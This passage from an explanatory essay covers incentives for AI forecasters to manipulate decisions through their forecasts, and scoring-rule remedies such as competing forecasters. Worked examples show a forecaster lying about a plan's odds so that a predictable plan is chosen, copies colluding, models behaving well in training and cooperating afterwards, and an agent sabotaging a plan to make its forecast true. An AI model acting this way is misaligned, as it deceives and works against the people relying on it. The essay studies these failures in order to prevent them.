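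That seems right as far as incentives go, and the new data may help. The next Predictor can learn how the desk responds to forecasts if the records include each announcement and result. Without the announcements, it may treat a result that a forecast influenced as what would have happened anyway. A good approximation to the Bayesian posterior should assign probability to both explanations, whereas an ordinary model might assign high probability to the wrong one.

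Selection between training runs is harder to prevent. The paper's rules forbid using deployment results to choose future Predictors, but a company whose forecasts keep failing will want to change its design, and customers will drop forecasters that seem unreliable. If a forecaster seems reliable partly because its forecasts help cause the outcomes they predict, these choices favour forecasters that steer outcomes, even though every training run follows the rules. A developer could reduce this pressure by comparing designs on events that their forecasts couldn't have affected, such as old events missing from the training data.

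Bengio and colleagues also leave out of scope honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, people who misuse an honest Predictor, and users who craft questions to fool it. Their safety result doesn't show that agents built around a Predictor are safe, or that several Predictors remain safe when they interact. The paper gives requirements for sorting facts from claims but no finished method, and it reports no experiments with a working system.

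When asked in a talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, which part of the project might be hardest, Bengio (2025) named the risk that statements about things nobody observes directly could drift from their intended meaning. For example, a Predictor might come to treat "the agent solved 80 customers' problems" as meaning "the log will show 80 closed tickets". Its forecasts would then match the log perfectly, even if the agent were closing tickets without solving the customers' problems.

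## Forecasts that decide which action is taken

In the earlier second-shift example, any single forecast became inaccurate once the agent announced it. The head of support could instead ask for two conditional forecasts, which state what will happen if someone takes a given action. The agent would forecast 90% with the extra shift and 40% without it, and both forecasts are accurate whichever option the head of support then takes.

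Boeken and colleagues work out when this solution is reliable. Suppose we know which things can influence which, but nothing more. Then we can be sure that an accurate conditional forecast exists only when the announcement affects the outcome solely through the action. If the staff also work harder or give up after hearing the forecast, there may again be no accurate forecast.

### How a forecaster can choose the plan

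Conditional forecasts give a forecaster another way to influence the outcome, even if it does none of the work and the staff never hear its forecasts. Suppose the head of support is choosing between two plans for the backlog. Plan A moves three people from the phones to the old tickets and has a 60% chance of success. Plan B leaves everyone where they are and has a 5% chance. A forecaster that knows these figures reports a chance of success for each plan, and the head of support chooses the plan with the higher reported chance. On Friday, the head of support scores the forecast for that plan with the quadratic score used for public announcements, 1 minus twice the squared error.

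If the forecaster is honest, the head of support takes plan A and the forecaster scores 0.52 on average. If it falsely reports a 4% chance of success for A and an honest 5% for B, the head of support takes plan B and the forecaster scores 0.905 on average, because near-certain failure is easy to predict. Nobody tries A, so the records contain no sign of the lie.

With two plans and this score, lying improves the agent's expected score whenever the plans' chances of success add up to less than 100%. It wouldn't in the second-shift example, where the chances were 90% and 40%. The danger is greatest when the better plan is a gamble and the other will predictably fail.

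In Hudson's medical example, an intensive-care unit gives extra care to patients whose forecast risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. A forecaster maximizing its score would announce exactly 70%, so these patients would get no extra care and 90% of them would die. Asking for conditional forecasts, one with extra care and one without, doesn't solve this by itself. Honest forecasts lead the unit to give extra care and score 0.68, while exaggerating the risk with extra care to 95% leads the unit to withhold it and scores 0.82.

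Scientist AI's guardrail also compares forecasts for two actions, releasing an answer and withholding it. But its designers avoid this incentive by never training the Predictor on what happens after either action.

### What a scoring rule can't do

The computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that changing the formula won't solve the problem if the new formula doesn't depend on which outcome the principal wants. If the principal always takes the action with the best forecast, no such "symmetric" formula can ensure that a single forecaster does best by being honest about the action taken and leading the principal to the right one.

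They also proved that if the forecasts determine the choice without any randomness, no rule can make honesty about every action strictly better than lying. For example, if the head of support will take plan A either way, changing the forecast for B from 5% to 10% affects neither the choice nor the score.

Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, describe every scoring rule that does make honesty optimal, for any way of choosing an action. Let P be the full table of forecasts, with a probability for each outcome o under each action i. Let Dᵢ(P) be the probability that the principal takes action i after seeing the table. If the principal takes action i and outcome o follows, the score must be

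G(P) − G′(P)·P + G′ᵢₒ(P) / Dᵢ(P)

G is a convex function, G′ contains its slope for each entry in the table, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The slope must be zero for any action the principal is certain not to take. An honest forecaster's average score is G(P).

The function must be convex because the average score for any fixed report is linear in the true probabilities. If a forecaster always makes the best report, its average score is the maximum of these linear functions, and a maximum of linear functions is always convex.

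We can use this to test the quadratic score. An honest forecaster expects to score 0.52 if plan A has a 40% chance of success and plan B has none, and the same if the chances are reversed. Halfway between these cases, both plans have a 20% chance and the expected score is 0.68. A convex function can't be higher at the midpoint than at both ends, so the quadratic score fails the test when the principal picks the plan more likely to succeed.

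In *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, Frongillo and Kash (2012) derive the same formula from a theorem that also covers payments in auctions. They also show that ruling out some of the beliefs a forecaster might hold usually doesn't make new scoring rules possible. For example, knowing that a forecaster thinks only in whole percentages wouldn't give the head of support any new scoring rules.

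### Sometimes taking the worse plan

The formula can make honesty about every action strictly best if the principal always gives each action some chance of being taken. Suppose the head of support takes the plan with the better forecast 99% of the time and the other plan 1% of the time. Under the ordinary quadratic score, the lie still earns 0.89 on average, compared with 0.52 for honesty. The head of support therefore also has to divide each score by the probability of taking that plan, which multiplies a score on the rarely taken plan by 100.

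The average score is then the same as if the desk had tried and scored both plans. Honest forecasts score an average of 0.52 + 0.905, or 1.425. Falsely reporting 4% for plan A lowers that plan's part of the score from 0.52 to −0.107, which reduces the total to 0.798.

This does little harm at the support desk, where taking plan B one week in a hundred lowers the chance of clearing the backlog from 60% to 59.45%. But the intensive-care unit would have to deny extra care to one patient in a hundred at random, raising that patient's risk of death from 20% to 90%. If the staff refused, and the forecaster expected them to, the forecaster would again gain by lying.

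Hudson adds that people often don't know the exact probabilities with which they will act, and that very small probabilities require enormous amounts of training data. A choice made one time in a million may never come up in training, and then the model can't learn from it.

### Rewarding the result

A principal can instead use an asymmetric rule that rewards the forecaster more for success than for failure. Othman and Sandholm found such a rule for two outcomes. It is the same as the ticket agent's score, 2YF − F², where Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and F is the forecast for the chosen plan. Under this rule, an honest forecaster averages 0.36 if the head of support takes plan A and 0.0025 if they take plan B, so it has no reason to steer them to B.

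Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer studied such decision scoring rules more generally in 2020. They found that when there are many possible outcomes, the principal can get a single forecaster to reveal the best action and its expected value, but essentially nothing more. The head of support therefore learns the average but not the chance of a very bad week, as with the ticket agent's weekly score.

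The principal also has to put a value on the result. They can wait and rate the one that occurs instead of rating every possible result in advance. But if the rating is wrong, the forecaster will recommend actions that exploit the mistake, such as a plan that closes tickets without solving anyone's problem. Hudson points out that some outcomes might also change what the principal values or their ability to report it.

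These rules work less well in a decision market, where traders bet on what each action would lead to and the principal takes the action with the best final price. Chen and Kash discuss an example from Othman and Sandholm. A trader believes that two plans have an 80% and a 75% chance of success, but the market prices them at 80% and 30%. If the trader corrects the second price to 75%, the principal still takes the first plan and the trader earns nothing. If the trader instead pushes the second price to 81%, the principal takes the worse plan, and the trader is paid for reducing the squared error from 0.2025 to 0.0036. Later traders who share the same beliefs have no reason to correct the price.

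Choosing the plan at random doesn't necessarily fix such a market. In one design that Chen and Kash tried, the principal picks one of two plans, each with a probability proportional to its forecast. A single forecaster would be honest under the matching score. But if the market correctly prices the plans at 80% and 70%, a trader who agrees with both prices and expects to trade last gains by moving both to 75%. The principal then can't tell which plan is better, and the next such trader would leave the prices there.

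Chen and Kash suggest occasionally picking a trader at random and paying for that trader's whole forecast, instead of only for the change it made. This would give the trader a reason to correct the prices, but it would cost the principal more.

### Two forecasters scored against each other

Hudson keeps the symmetric score and adds a second forecaster. Both forecast the outcome of every action. For each action, the principal believes the more favourable forecast, then takes the action that looks best. Each forecaster's reward is its own score for the chosen action minus the other's score, so one can gain only what the other loses.

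Suppose both forecasters honestly report 5% for plan B.

| Forecasts for plan A | Plan taken | Forecaster 1's average reward | Forecaster 2's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report 60% | A | 0 | 0 |
| Forecaster 1 reports 4%, forecaster 2 reports 60% | A | −0.63 | 0.63 |
| Both report 4% | B | 0 | 0 |

If both report 4% for plan A, they get plan B chosen but gain nothing. Both scores rise by 0.385 because B is easier to predict, and the equal increases cancel out. Either of them could then gain 0.63 by going back to 60% for plan A, since the head of support would believe the higher figure.

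Exaggerating also fails. If forecaster 1 reports 70% for plan B, the head of support chooses B, and forecaster 1 loses an average of 0.845 to a rival that honestly reported 5%.

Hudson proves that this holds in general when all the forecasters know the true probabilities. An equilibrium is a set of forecasts in which no forecaster can gain by changing only its own. In every equilibrium, the principal takes the action they would have taken with full knowledge, and every forecast for that action is honest. With more than two forecasters, each is rewarded with its score minus the others' average. Hudson also proves that no other kind of symmetric rule can guarantee these results for every set of preferences the principal might have. A developer therefore can't expect such an incentive for honesty to appear by accident.

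Forecasts for the actions not taken may be wrong, but only by a limited amount. Suppose plan C has a 55% chance and both forecasters report 30% for it. One of them could raise its forecast to 61%, get C chosen over A and win, because it would be off by six points and its rival by 25. So in equilibrium, the forecasts for C can't be off by more than about five points. The forecasts for B could be much less accurate, since nobody could get B chosen without claiming more than 60%.

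The principal could make honesty strictly best for every action by always taking an action the forecasters disagree about, whenever there is one. But real forecasters will disagree slightly about almost everything, so the principal would be choosing more or less at random. A better option is to randomise only among actions the principal would be willing to take. Hudson shows that, under mild conditions, this gives the forecasters a strict reason to be honest about all of those actions, so the intensive-care unit would never have to deny a patient extra care for the sake of the forecasts.

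Principals who do not want to ignore the less favourable of two forecasts can average them instead, provided their preferences meet a standard consistency condition. Averaging can fail with three forecasters. Suppose all three falsely report 0% for plan A and honestly report 55% for plan C. Even if one switches to 100% for A and 0% for C, the averages are 33% and 37%, so C still wins and no forecaster can gain by being the only one to tell the truth. Hudson shows that the problem disappears if forecasters can act in groups, or if the principal occasionally leaves a randomly chosen forecaster out of the average.

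The actions also need precise descriptions. "Bring in a second shift" leaves open who will work it, and a forecaster might influence that choice instead. Spelling out every detail could produce thousands of plans, but the principal can split them into two groups, ask for forecasts for each group, keep the better group and repeat, which takes ten rounds for about 1,000 plans.

### A small experiment

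Hudson tested the idea in a simulation with eight possible actions, eight possible outcomes and eight variables describing each situation. A neural network with random settings determined the true probabilities. A simulated principal with random preferences usually took the actions that looked best, but had some chance of taking any action. Training deliberately gave the forecasting models credit for influencing the principal's choice.

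One model trained alone, and another competed against an exact copy of itself. In a third version, a single model made two forecasts, each with different parts of it randomly switched off, so the forecasts differed slightly.

The model that trained alone became the most accurate about the actions the principal took, because it steered the principal towards actions with predictable outcomes. Its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the principal's results stopped improving. Both competing versions kept improving on all three measures, and they beat the lone model by statistically significant margins in overall accuracy and the principal's results.

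Hudson then tried to train manipulation out of models that had already learned it. Competition against an exact copy worked about as well as removing the credit for influencing the choice. When the competing forecasts differed slightly, competition reduced manipulation faster and more than removing the credit did.

A developer who can remove that credit therefore gains little from adding an exact copy. Competition is more useful when the developer can't easily remove the credit, for example because customers keep whichever forecaster has the best record. The results barely changed when Hudson averaged the forecasts, used the quadratic score or limited the principal to above-median actions. But the models were tiny, and the experiment didn't test whether a capable language model would find other ways to influence the choice.

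### Collusion, copies and unequal knowledge

Two forecasters can't raise their combined reward by colluding, because their rewards always sum to zero. They could still collude for other reasons. Suppose both prefer plan B for reasons unrelated to the score, and agree to report 4% for plan A. Either could earn 0.63 by breaking the agreement, so it holds only if each cares more about plan B than about that reward, or expects the other to retaliate later.

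Training should make such agreements rare, since it rewards whichever forecaster breaks them. A pair could keep one going throughout training only by somehow resisting that pressure. But models that had learned some other goal might behave well in training and cooperate with each other afterwards, and the scoring rule can't prevent this.

An advantage of using two copies of one model is that neither is likely to be consistently better than the other. But copies may also find it easier to coordinate. If each expects the other to do exactly what it does, both earn zero whether they forecast honestly or tell the same lie, so neither has a reason to prefer the truth. Hudson's training method avoids this by holding the copy's forecast fixed when it updates the model. A developer who instead compared pairs by their total reward would learn nothing, because every pair's total is zero.

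Unequal knowledge is a more serious problem, because it can bring back the motive to influence the choice. Suppose both forecasters know that plan A has a 60% chance of success. Forecaster 1 knows that plan D has a 40% chance, but forecaster 2 mistakenly thinks D is certain to fail.

1. Forecaster 1 reports 61% for D, so the head of support takes it instead of A.
2. Forecaster 1 is off by 21 points and forecaster 2 by 40, so forecaster 1 earns 0.23 on average.
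3. Forecaster 2 doesn't try to prevent this, because it believes that D will fail and that it will win.
4. The desk's chance of clearing the backlog falls from 60% to 40%.

Averaging the forecasts wouldn't help, because Forecaster 1 could also report 0% for plan A. That would bring A's average down to 30%, below D's 30.5%.

Training both forecasters together should narrow such gaps, but nobody has established how small they need to be. Another remedy is to give two copies of a model inputs with small random differences, so that neither has a predictable advantage. Hudson's forecasts stayed honest in the simulation despite differing slightly. However, small random differences are a weaker test than one forecaster knowing something important that the other doesn't.

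If the principal can rate results, a simpler arrangement works better when forecasters have unequal knowledge. One forecaster recommends a plan and earns a reward in proportion to how well it turns out. Another then forecasts that plan's outcome and receives an ordinary accuracy score. The recommender wants the best plan, and the other forecaster can't affect the choice, so both do best by being honest even when their knowledge differs. However, the desk benefits less from combining what they know.

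An advantage of Hudson's design is that the principal never has to turn a result into a reward. But the principal has to compare forecasts, and when each forecast covers thousands of possible outcomes, that may be harder than judging the one that occurs. A forecaster may also look for plans whose forecasts appeal to the principal because the principal misunderstands them.

Neither forecaster in Hudson's design should carry out the plan. Suppose the ticket agent is forecaster 1 and will also do the work. It can report 0% for plan A, let the head of support choose A because of the rival's 60% forecast, and then make sure that A fails. The sabotage makes the agent's forecast perfect and gives it a score of 0.72. Under the decision scoring rule 2YF − F², by contrast, success raises the agent's score whenever its forecast is above zero.

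### Accuracy that serves the actor's aims

Boeken and colleagues treat an accurate forecast and a good decision as separate goals. In the original example, the forecaster gets plan B chosen and forecasts its outcome accurately. It therefore meets a standard that checks only the forecast for the action taken, even though it works against the head of support.

They also prove that ordinary accuracy scores can fail even that standard if there are no limits on how the principal might choose. Some principals would take the less predictable action whenever the forecasts were close to the truth, so a forecaster could score better by misreporting everything. A workable rule therefore needs some knowledge of how the principal chooses, or more data about what happened.

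If the principal always takes the action with the highest expected value, the rule described earlier (a reward for the result plus a smaller one for accuracy) ensures that the agent is honest about the action taken and that the principal chooses the right one. Suppose a success is worth 1 and a failure 0, and the accuracy reward is a weight times (1 − squared error).

| Weight on accuracy | Average reward if honesty leads to plan A | Average reward if a lie leads to plan B |
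|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 4.40 | 4.81 |

The weight has to be smaller than the gap in expected value between any two actions. That gap is 0.55 here, so a weight of 0.5 is safe. The principal has to know a lower limit on the gap before seeing the forecasts. That may be possible for a choice between a risky operation and no operation, but two similar plans might differ by only 0.01. The accuracy reward would then be so small that the forecaster might not bother to forecast carefully.

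With only two outcomes, the head of support could use 2YF − F² without knowing the gap. The extra accuracy reward is more useful when they want the probability of each possible ticket total as well as the average.

Boeken and colleagues' other solution removes the reward for choosing a predictable action. The forecaster gains from plan B only because B's outcome is less uncertain. The principal can eliminate this gain by estimating how far the forecast is from the true probability and penalising only that distance.

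This requires at least two results for each action taken. Suppose ten similar support desks receive the same forecasts, all take plan A, and six succeed. The squared difference between a forecast of 4% and the observed success rate of 60% is 0.314. The principal subtracts a correction for chance of 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 9 = 0.027, leaving a penalty of 0.287. An honest forecast has an average penalty of zero for either plan. The method also works when announcing the forecasts affects the outcome in other ways, such as by encouraging the staff, provided an accurate forecast exists.

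The forecaster then has no incentive either to steer the desks to plan B or to avoid doing so. The principal could change this by adding a reward for success. An honest forecaster would incur no penalty under either plan, so it would prefer plan A however heavily the principal penalised inaccuracy, and the principal wouldn't need to know the gap between the plans.
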